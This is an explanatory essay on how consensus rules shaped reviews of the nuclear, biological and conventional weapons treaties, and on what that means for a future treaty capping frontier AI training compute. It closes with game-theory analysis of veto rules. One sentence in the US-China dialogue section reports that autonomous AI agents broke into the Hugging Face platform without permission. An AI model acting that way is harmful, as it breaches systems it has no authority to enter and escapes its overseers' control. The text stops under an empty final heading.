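# Consensus reviews of an international AI agreement, and how their results could bind states

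## What a treaty review does, and what exists so far for frontier AI

A treaty review is a meeting at which the states that have consented to a treaty's obligations, called its parties, examine how it is working and decide what to do next. Many arms control and environmental treaties provide for one. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, called for a conference five years after it entered into force and allowed more at five-year intervals. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar clause, which also requires the review to take account of new scientific and technological developments.

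Negotiators write a treaty for the circumstances they know, and the text is hard to change afterwards. A formal amendment usually binds only the states that accept it, and collecting acceptances can take years. A review gives governments a set date to ask whether the others have kept their commitments and whether the text still covers what AI laboratories can now do. It also gives weaker states some leverage over stronger ones. Most parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for promises from the states that have them, and at its reviews they can ask about those promises.

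The need is greater for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the development of their successors. Suppose states agreed to cap the computing operations a developer may use to train one model. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so a cap that prevented dangerous systems in its first year might allow them a few years later, even if everyone complied. Someone has to be able to lower the cap, or to raise it if the fear behind it turns out to be misplaced.

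### Review conferences and standing conferences

A review conference typically meets for a few weeks. The delegates try to agree on an outcome document, which records their findings and commitments. If they fail, the next full review may be five years away.

A conference of the parties is a standing body that meets regularly, often every year, and can take whatever decisions the treaty assigns to it. The UN climate convention works this way. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention meet annually and also hold a special session about every five years to review the whole treaty. A standing body is attractive for a fast-moving technology because delegates can return the next year to a question they could not settle. But frequent meetings are no use if the treaty gives delegates nothing to decide, and several of the bodies described below have that problem.

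### Consensus, unanimity and votes

Most reviews make decisions by consensus. The chair asks whether any delegation objects to the proposed text and, if none does, declares it adopted. No state has to voice support, so a government that dislikes the text can let it pass by staying silent and explain its misgivings in a statement afterwards.

Unanimity is stricter than consensus because every state has to say yes. Suppose a treaty has 100 parties, of which 60 support a proposal and 40 dislike it, but not enough to object. The proposal would pass by consensus but fail if unanimity were required. If one of the 40 then formally objects, there is no longer consensus, even though 60 states still support the proposal and only one has opposed it outright. If the rules allow a decision by two-thirds of those present and voting, and the other 39 abstain, the proposal passes by 60 to 1, since abstentions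 do not normally count as votes.

Consensus is easier to reach than unanimity when several states are lukewarm, but a single determined state can block either. Its objection can leave a review with no agreed result, as happened in reviews of weapons agreements in 2026.

### Political commitments, binding decisions and enforcement

News reports tend to call anything two governments announce together an "agreement", which hides large differences in what the governments have taken on.

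A political commitment is a promise without legal force. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying in one sentence that humans would take part in "any military decisions" and elsewhere that the rule covers only "major" military actions. No common text settles which he meant, because the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise may still be worth having, since leaders do keep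 political commitments and can make them quickly without a parliament, but a review would have no agreed text to measure conduct against.

A binding decision creates or changes a legal duty for the parties. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already controls, and the new limits then bind all of them. The outcome document of a review conference does not normally create or change a legal duty by itself, even when every party adopted it.

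A treaty duty is enforceable if someone can establish that a state has breached it and attach consequences to the breach, even against that state's will. A duty can be legally binding without being enforceable, for example if no inspector may check compliance and no body may rule on it. Governments also take measures against each other where no treaty duty exists. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent, without having to show that China had broken any agreement.

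### The Council of Europe's convention

The only binding treaty written specifically for AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Since 5 September 2024, states have been able to sign its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China.

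A state that signs the convention becomes a party only once it ratifies, often after a vote in its parliament. As of that October count, only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the legal site LexBlog. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. If the other four ratifications had all arrived in mid-December 2026, the convention would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

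In the meantime, the general law of treaties requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's object and purpose, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) notes in summarising the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. Jimoh calls the convention in its present condition "expressive hard law". It has the form of a treaty but for now works mainly as a signal, so governments can take credit for supporting it before they have to change anything at home. The EU, the only signatory to have ratified so far, could move first partly because its existing AI Act meant that ratifying required little change. Its declaration on ratifying names that Act as the means by which it will apply the convention to private companies.

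Even once in force, the convention would hardly affect frontier development. According to the Council of Europe, it does not cover national defence, and parties may exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development, unless testing a system may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. On that wording, a company could train a model far more capable than any that exists now and remain outside the treaty for most of the process. The convention nominally covers private companies, but each party may choose between applying the convention's principles to them directly and taking "other measures". *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a 2025 study led by Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, describes the result as an exemption for most private-sector activity and predicts that it will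 limit the convention's effect, though it otherwise credits the flexible, technology-neutral design.

The convention provides for a conference of the parties. The Council of Europe's *The Conference of the Parties* describes its job as advancing the treaty's implementation and modernisation, so it would be a standing forum for keeping the text current. However, it would issue findings and recommendations, and could not set a limit that a reluctant party must obey. Portfolio's article describes it as neither a court nor a sanctioning authority, but says it could interpret the convention and, over time, build shared expectations of what compliance means. That slow influence may be one reason governments hesitate to ratify.

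### The UN forums and Singapore's proposal

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments in which companies, researchers and civil society also take part. It first met in July 2026 and is due to meet again in May 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the evidence on the technology's risks and benefits. The Assembly asked the panel for reports that inform policy without prescribing it. Because no treaty underlies these bodies, they have no parties. They could supply a review with a common set of facts, which would help when governments disagree about what AI systems can do, but they cannot impose duties on anyone.

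Some governments want more than this. Alongside the UN General Assembly in September 2026, more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that calls for binding international oversight of frontier AI models by governments but is not itself binding. In the same week, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly that states should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

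A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles, creates institutions and leaves detailed obligations for later. The UN climate convention is the usual model. Balakrishnan also suggested an institution for common technical standards, citing the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as examples. He asked for testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and a meaningful stake for every state, including those without advanced models. He did not ask for a halt to development because he thought it was too late for one, given great-power rivalry and the money at stake.

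He offered this as an idea to explore, without a draft. The choice of form still matters for reviews, because a government that signs a framework convention accepts few obligations at first. That makes signing easier but leaves nearly all the substance to later meetings. If one state can block decisions at those meetings, the treaty may never go beyond its initial principles.

### The US-China dialogue

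The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration's new arrangement in September 2026, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the two sides. After the summit, each government published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two texts side by side, and they match closely. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel through which each country can contact the other about AI incidents. However, the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council calls it AI.

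Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had made clear at the time which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first need domestic rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and employ technical staff to run the system. In his view, one likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent that gets into computer systems in either country without permission. This had already happened that summer, when agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The channel was still under construction by 11 November, judging by a speech by Bessent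 covered in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Bessent added that the two governments meant to exchange good practice in testing new models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. Trump then announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would contain or when negotiations would start. The US-China AI dialogue was to hold its next session on 27 November, according to a single report published beforehand in the Taiwanese press, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It remains unconfirmed whether that session took place and what it produced.

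The dialogue is thin but still valuable. Unlike the Council of Europe's convention, it includes both leading AI powers, and a quick warning in a crisis could matter more than much treaty text. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship could bear. But the two governments have agreed only to talk and to notify each other, and have set no limit on what either may build. According to VOA, Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

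None of these arrangements limits the development of frontier AI, and none has a review whose decisions could bind a state that disagrees. Research groups outside government have published draft treaties that do set limits, such as caps on training compute.

If states do adopt such limits, they will have to revisit them, probably more often than every five years. The agreement would have little effect unless the United States and China both joined, and each is likely to insist on being able to refuse a change it considers dangerous to itself. A consensus rule would allow that, but it would give every other party the same power, including one that has fallen behind and wants looser limits, or one accused of a breach. Can a review that any party can block keep such an agreement working?

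## How consensus reviews have ended for nuclear, biological and autonomous weapons

Nobody has reviewed an agreement on frontier AI yet, so the closest evidence comes from three older weapons treaties whose parties decide by consensus. Parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have held eleven review conferences since 1975. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have argued about inspections since the 1990s. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its parties met in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate rules for weapons that select and attack targets without human input.

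### The nuclear treaty's eleven reviews

The NPT has 191 parties. The treaty allows five of them (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) to have nuclear weapons, but its Article VI requires them to pursue disarmament. The others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify that promise. At each review, the parties try to adopt an outcome document that covers both sets of obligations.

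| Year | Agreed outcome document? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | The president wrote a compromise declaration and delegates adopted it |
| 1980 | No | Delegates disagreed about disarmament, above all about a ban on nuclear tests |
| 1985 | Yes | The final declaration set out both sides' views on a test ban |
| 1990 | No | The test ban divided the delegates again |
| 1995 | In part | Parties extended the treaty indefinitely but could not agree on a review of how it was working |
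| 2000 | Yes | The nuclear powers accepted thirteen steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Arguments over the agenda took up much of the conference |
| 2010 | Yes | Delegates adopted an action plan of 64 points |
| 2015 | No | The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on the Middle East |
| 2022 | No | Russia objected to passages on Ukrainian nuclear plants under its control |
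| 2026 | No | The United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran, and the president did not put the text forward |

Delegates agreed on a full outcome document four times and failed six times, with a mixed result in 1995. Until 2022, they had never failed outright twice in a row.

The successes did not depend on good relations between the great powers. Before the 1985 conference, nuclear arsenals were almost at their Cold War height and Israel had destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union still worked together to get a text through. Clever drafting also helped delegates get past a disagreement over nuclear tests. Most delegations regretted that there was no complete ban, while a few governments did not want one at that point. The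 delegates wrote both views into the declaration and attributed the minority view to "certain states", so neither side had to give up its position. In 2010 the conference president published the account of past performance on his own responsibility, and delegates adopted only the plan for the future.

Both methods work when governments only need to record opinions. They would be little help in setting a training-compute limit, because a treaty cannot contain two values for the same limit.

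### The failures of 2015 and 2022

The 2015 dispute grew out of the consensus reached in 2010, when parties agreed to hold a conference in 2012 on ridding the Middle East of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The conference never met. Egypt and other Arab states came to the 2015 review wanting a firm date, and the last draft asked the UN Secretary-General to convene the conference by March 2016. The United States, supported by Britain and Canada, called the deadline arbitrary and refused to accept it. Israel, whose undeclared arsenal was the main Arab concern, is not a party to the NPT and had no vote or veto. Because delegates adopt an outcome document as a whole, the dispute also blocked everything they had drafted on inspections, disarmament and nuclear energy.

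In 2022 the conference met six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, while Russian forces were occupying the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Russia would not accept the final draft without major changes to the passages on Ukrainian nuclear facilities under its control, according to UN News. The conference president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, asked the other delegations whether they could accept Russia's changes, and they could not. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, thought the vast majority of parties considered the draft imperfect but worth having.

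News reports fairly described this as a Russian veto, but any text that satisfied Russia would have met an objection from another state. The case also shows that a state can block a review's finding about its own conduct, a problem that better drafting would not fix. An AI agreement would have the same problem if one party accused another of training a model above the limit.

### The four drafts of 2026

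The 2026 conference opened in New York in late April, two months after the United States and Israel had begun a second war against Iran. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a short draft early to try to avoid a rush in the final week, then repeatedly cut it. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, count five drafts and report that the text shrank from 13 pages to eight. Viet counted four versions in his closing remarks.

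The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first and last drafts. The first draft stressed the urgency of disarmament and criticised states for modernising and expanding their arsenals. It also addressed pledges not to use nuclear weapons first and a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, which had expired in February. The last draft omitted all of this, along with a passage on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, and included more wording on dialogue, crisis communication and voluntary measures to reduce risk.

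The five nuclear powers spent much of the conference accusing one another of arms build-ups and secret tests, but they cooperated to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, Flatoff and Kimball report. Viet, who told the delegates at the end that his goal was "to make everyone equally unhappy", also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme and another on safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because of Russian objections. Dropping them annoyed Japan, South Korea and several European governments.

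Powerful states did not win every argument. The United States wanted to delete a passage supporting the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions and has not entered into force. Most other parties refused, and the passage stayed. Delegates in the majority can also threaten to withhold their agreement, and a government that wants an agreed text has to guess whether they mean it.

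Viet issued a near-final version at midnight, as the last day began. Only one paragraph was still in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in full. Most of it is general, stressing the importance of keeping inspection agreements, expressing concern about unresolved breaches and calling for a prompt return to compliance. It ends by emphasising that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons."

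According to diplomats who spoke anonymously to Flatoff and Kimball, the US delegation insisted on naming Iran, and Iran refused. It also objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage condemning the US and Israeli attacks on Iran's safeguarded nuclear facilities.

The disputed sentence would have changed very little in law, because the NPT already forbids Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. The word "never" goes further than the treaty, since Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice, but an outcome document could not have removed that right. The two governments mainly disagreed about which country the record would name as the offender.

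Viet then decided not to formally propose a text, which would have forced a state to object in front of the whole conference. Elbahtimy, who was there, points out that the objector would have been either Iran or the United States, depending on which version Viet proposed, so the president would in effect have chosen which of them took the blame. "No one [state] blocked consensus because I realized there was not consensus," Viet told reporters afterwards, explaining that he had wanted to stay neutral.

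A state that publicly blocks a popular text has to explain itself to its allies and to everyone who spent four weeks negotiating. In 2026 no state formally objected, so none had to do this, but each side could then give its own account of what had happened. The US representative said that his government had been ready to join a consensus on the last draft and that Iran had held the other parties hostage. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) puts more weight on the US insistence on naming Iran while leaving out the attacks. Both accounts fit the known facts.

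Agreement on one sentence might not have saved the conference. Chatham House thinks that another dispute might have broken the deal if Iran had not, and Elbahtimy lists many differences that could have done so. He also noticed that the deletions had left many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether the document passed. Negotiators who search for wording nobody will block may end up with a text that few people care enough about to defend.

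The United States made a last attempt to save the paragraphs on improving future reviews by proposing to adopt them as a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal, but Russia rejected it and China argued that delegates could not select one part of a package. Chatham House says Iran also blocked it. The paragraphs would have had the nuclear powers answer questions about their national reports at the next review, so the dispute over Iran also deprived the other parties of a modest gain in accountability. The delegates did agree to hold the next conference in 2031, after a proposal from the Netherlands and others to meet in 2030 failed to win consensus.

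### Autonomous weapons: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It is a framework convention whose five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. Its parties have sometimes reached consensus on binding law. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies were widely using them, and in 2003 they adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions.

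Talks on autonomous weapons have moved much more slowly. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban* reports that Russia and a few other countries blocked an attempt in 2018 to move the talks to a higher level. The 2021 review conference ended without a conclusive agreement.

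Each time, the parties gave the experts a slightly more concrete mandate. In 2021 it was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (reproduced in United Nations, 2022). By 2023 it was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025), without deciding what kind of instrument. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will wrote in its *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* that this heavily qualified wording gave only the illusion of approaching negotiations. But the experts did adopt a set of elements by consensus in September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged their report incomplete but good enough to start negotiating from.

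In October 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports. The resolution could not open negotiations inside the CCW. They could begin there only if no party blocked a mandate at the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November.

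The conference stalled on its first morning because Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate, and would not accept the agenda. Russia had used a similar tactic in 2024, when it would approve the rules of procedure only if observers were restricted, and so pushed the parties' annual meeting into informal session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024). In 2025 the parties avoided a repeat by skipping the general debate, and the whole annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

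As a result, delegates in 2026 spent much of the week behind closed doors. They also never examined how states were implementing the convention, which is the ordinary business of a review. Nakamitsu told reporters afterwards that procedural disagreements had prevented this, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Consensus applied to the agenda as well as the results, so a state could stop the discussion before anyone had proposed a finding.

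The dispute over the mandate continued in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks the wording through the week, and the table follows its chronology, which is the most detailed available. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, so his judgements are partisan.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
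| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
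| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority supported the first proposal, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. The United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Agenda on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In the final hours Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed.

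A mandate to negotiate a protocol commits governments to trying to agree on a treaty, while a mandate to elaborate an instrument can end, after two years of work, in voluntary guidelines. Without the reference to prohibitions and restrictions, the mandate also leaves open whether the instrument should forbid anything. The experts are to recommend the instrument's legal status by 2028, including whether it should become a binding protocol, and any party will then be able to block it from becoming one. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

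Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. She had a point, because the experts have a mandate to work on an instrument itself for the first time. But it took five years to get from "possible measures" to "an instrument", and armies were already using partly autonomous drones. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published before the conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch had accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus.

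Accounts differ on whether Russia was alone in opposing negotiations. A diplomat told the news agency AFP on the last night that only one delegation was actively opposing them. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were sheltering behind Russia, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting in the Guardian, lists Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, though it also describes European and NATO states in general as open to a protocol. It adds that diplomats accused the Russians of acting in bad faith but said the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept.

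A vote would have shown how many governments opposed the proposal. Under consensus, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay silent while another objects, so the number of visible objectors may understate the opposition.

### Biological weapons: the search for inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1994 its parties set up an Ad Hoc Group, which worked by consensus, to draft a binding protocol that would strengthen compliance. By spring 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had turned years of disputed text into a single compromise draft. Under the draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new international organisation would have visited some of these sites and investigated suspected breaches.

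In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and ruled out further work along the same lines. It argued that the protocol would not help verify compliance, because much of the equipment for making biological weapons is also used in medicine and industry. It also feared that visits would expose company secrets and its own defensive research. Other governments had reservations about parts of the draft, but none rejected it so completely.

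On the last day of the fifth review conference, in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Most delegations were furious, and the conference suspended its work for a year to avoid an outright failure. When delegates came back in November 2002, they agreed only to annual meetings on topics such as national laws and the security of dangerous microbes. These meetings had no power to negotiate. Nobody has formally abolished the Ad Hoc Group, but it has not met since 2001.

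Verification was hardly on the agenda for the next two decades. In 2022 the ninth review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group also decides by consensus, and the parties hoped that it would finish by the end of 2025. In December 2024 delegates discussed but did not adopt a package that would have created one body to assess new science and another to support international cooperation, with further talks on verification. The parties must hold their tenth review no later than 2027.

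In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. But the convention still has no verification protocol or inspectors, a quarter of a century after the United States rejected a draft protocol.

The protocol faced a technical objection as well as the veto. Part of the American argument in 2001 was that visits could not distinguish a weapons programme from a vaccine plant, and some specialists in biology and arms control agreed. If they were right, adopting the protocol by majority vote would not have solved the problem. However, the consensus rule prevented the states that believed in the protocol from adopting it within the convention and testing among themselves whether it worked.

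### Does a failed review damage the treaty?

Viet called the third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". At a press conference after the closing session, Nakamitsu noted that the NPT's legal obligations were still in place. She had predicted in 2022 that the treaty would not collapse, and it has not.

When a review ends without an outcome document, existing obligations stay in force. The duty not to acquire nuclear weapons is in the treaty itself. IAEA inspections rest on separate agreements between the agency and each state, so inspectors can continue without a review conference's approval, and they did so after every failure. Inspectors have had serious trouble in Iran, and in May 2026 the US representative complained that the Iranian government was refusing them access. But that trouble started before the conference failed, so the failure cannot have caused it.

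States have not treated a failed review as a reason to leave a treaty. South Africa, China and France all joined the NPT in the two years after its 1990 review failed, whereas North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, less than three years after the 2000 review succeeded. Parties to the biological convention adopted agreed declarations in 1980 and 1986 while the Soviet Union was running a huge secret weapons programme in breach of the convention, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. An agreed outcome document is therefore poor evidence that states are complying with a treaty.

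These events had other causes, such as the end of the Cold War and of apartheid. Eleven conferences are far too few to isolate the effect of a review, but they do show that a treaty can survive a failed one.

Most critics make the subtler claim that failed reviews damage the treaty slowly. Elbahtimy rejects as "self-soothing" the idea that parties can do without an outcome document because the treaty's daily work goes on. In his view, a treaty gets its strength from political authority and from governments' willingness to keep investing in it, and three failures weaken both. Chatham House praises the NPT's record, since far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s, but worries that this record will be harder to maintain without credible institutions. Governments might stay in the treaty while refusing stricter inspections, or quietly keep open the option of building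 a bomb.

The critics' argument is plausible but hard to test. It isn't refuted just because no collapse has happened, since trust could decline for decades before a state left. If governments began to cite failed reviews when they turned down new obligations, that would support the critics. General disappointment in New York is much weaker evidence.

The complaint about ignored commitments is better documented, but it is in some tension with the complaint about failed reviews, because governments made these commitments at reviews that succeeded. In 2000 the nuclear powers agreed to work for the early entry into force of the test ban treaty. Kimball counts nine countries whose failure to ratify still holds it up, among them the United States, China and Russia. The Middle East conference that parties promised in 2010 did not take place on schedule, and resentment over this contributed to the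 failure of the 2015 review. If non-nuclear states are losing faith in the NPT, broken promises may be doing more harm than the failure to agree on final documents, and the thin text of 2026 would have done little to restore that faith.

These cases don't show how the same treaties would have fared with majority voting. The CCW might have a mandate for a binding protocol. Russia and the United States might have ignored that mandate, or might never have joined a convention where they could be outvoted.

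The NPT is also resilient for a reason that might not apply to an AI agreement. Its main duties were complete in 1968 and do not need updating to keep their meaning, because a state either acquires a nuclear weapon or it does not. The parties to the CCW needed consensus to create new rules on autonomous weapons, and the parties to the biological convention needed it to create rules on inspections. Both groups have gone years without binding rules on these subjects. A treaty that capped training compute would fall between these cases. If a review failed, the cap would remain binding, as the NPT's duties did, but it would prevent less and less as training became more efficient.

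## Why states keep a veto, and what it does to what they can agree

A government that joins a treaty cannot know what the other parties will want from it in ten years. If a majority can change the rules, the government may later face a duty it would never have accepted at the start. A veto removes that danger but has a drawback, which economists have worked out fairly precisely. Most of their theory concerns unanimity, but it also applies to consensus because both rules let a single member block a decision.

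### Protection against other people's decisions

Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the classic account, separates two costs that a person can expect from group decisions. External costs come from the actions of others over whom the person has no direct control. Decision-making costs come from taking part, mostly the time and effort spent bargaining.

When a decision rule requires more people to agree, the expected external costs fall. Buchanan and Tullock argue that these costs reach zero under unanimity, because nobody will let others impose a cost that he can prevent. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) compares unanimity with a market, where a sale goes ahead only if buyer and seller both want it. Decision-making costs rise as more people must agree. They are lowest when one person decides for everyone, and can be very high under unanimity,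 since every member can hold out for a better deal. A sensible group picks the rule that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

For frontier AI, the external costs could be very large. A country might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and then lose a vote that bans the training runs it built them for. If it suspected a rival of cheating, it might also fear for its security. Such a country would understandably accept years of bargaining to keep a veto.

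But unanimity reduces external costs to zero only if doing nothing is harmless. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge this in their chapter on the unanimity rule, where they count a failure to take beneficial joint action as a failure to remove an external cost. A training-compute limit weakens with age, so a state that blocks an update leaves all the others exposed to a growing risk that their own vetoes can't prevent.

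### When nobody can enforce a vote

Buchanan and Tullock were writing about constitutions, and a state with a constitution can usually make an outvoted minority obey. Nobody can make the United States or China obey a vote they lose. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003), the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli ask which voting rules governments would respect if the only penalty for ignoring a vote was the loss of future cooperation.

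In their model, a group of governments meets repeatedly, and each time it decides whether to take a joint action that works only if everyone takes part. Each government receives the same benefit if the action works. Taking part costs some governments less than this benefit and others more, and no government knows in advance which side it will be on next time. After the vote, each one decides whether to comply. An outvoted government complies only if

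cost − benefit ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U

The left side is what the government saves by defecting. On the right, U is its average gain per meeting from cooperation, and δ measures how much it values a gain at the next meeting compared with the same gain today. This condition is not needed under unanimity, because no government has to act against its own wishes.

An invented example shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose three governments each receive 10 from a joint action, and each faces a cost of either 4 or 19, with equal probability and independently of the others. If the action goes ahead with two in favour, they gain 6 each and the third loses 9, so the group gains 3. If someone could enforce the result, a two-thirds rule would be best, giving each government an average of 1.125 per meeting, compared with 0.75 under unanimity. But an outvoted government saves 9 by defecting, so it complies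 only if δ is at least 8/9, or about 0.89. If δ is lower, the two-thirds rule breaks down.

In a larger group, raising the required majority to nine-tenths would not reduce an outvoted government's temptation to defect, because defecting would still save it just as much. Maggi and Morelli find that only unanimity removes this temptation. In their model, the best rule that governments will respect is therefore either unanimity or the majority rule that would be ideal with enforcement.

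This is a good argument for the veto, but in the same model a group can sometimes do without one. Frequent meetings help, because the next gain comes sooner. If a government values a gain next year at 97% of the same gain today, in the example it would accept being outvoted at annual meetings, but not at meetings five years apart, where δ falls to 0.86. Low stakes help too. For some values of δ, the best arrangement is majority voting on technical questions and unanimity on sensitive ones, which is roughly the European Union's practice. Payments to the losing side widen the range of δ in which majority voting works, though not enough when governments care very little about the future. If a group can admit new members over time, its best rule may change from unanimity to majority voting, but never the other way.

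Two of Maggi and Morelli's assumptions fit frontier AI badly. The first is that governments choose the rule without knowing who will lose under it, but the leading AI powers can guess that they would lose most from a tighter limit. The second, in the main version of the model, is that joint action fails if any one state stays out. A limit on frontier training might fail without the United States or China, but it would survive if a country with no large data centres ignored it.

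So the enforcement argument supports a veto for a few states much better than a veto for every party. In their closing remarks, Maggi and Morelli similarly suggest that when some countries have less to lose from a break-up, the best workable system may give a veto only to those countries, though this is an intuition they have not proved. The other parties would probably resent such an arrangement, as many already resent the privileges of the five nuclear powers.

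### Equal votes and unequal power

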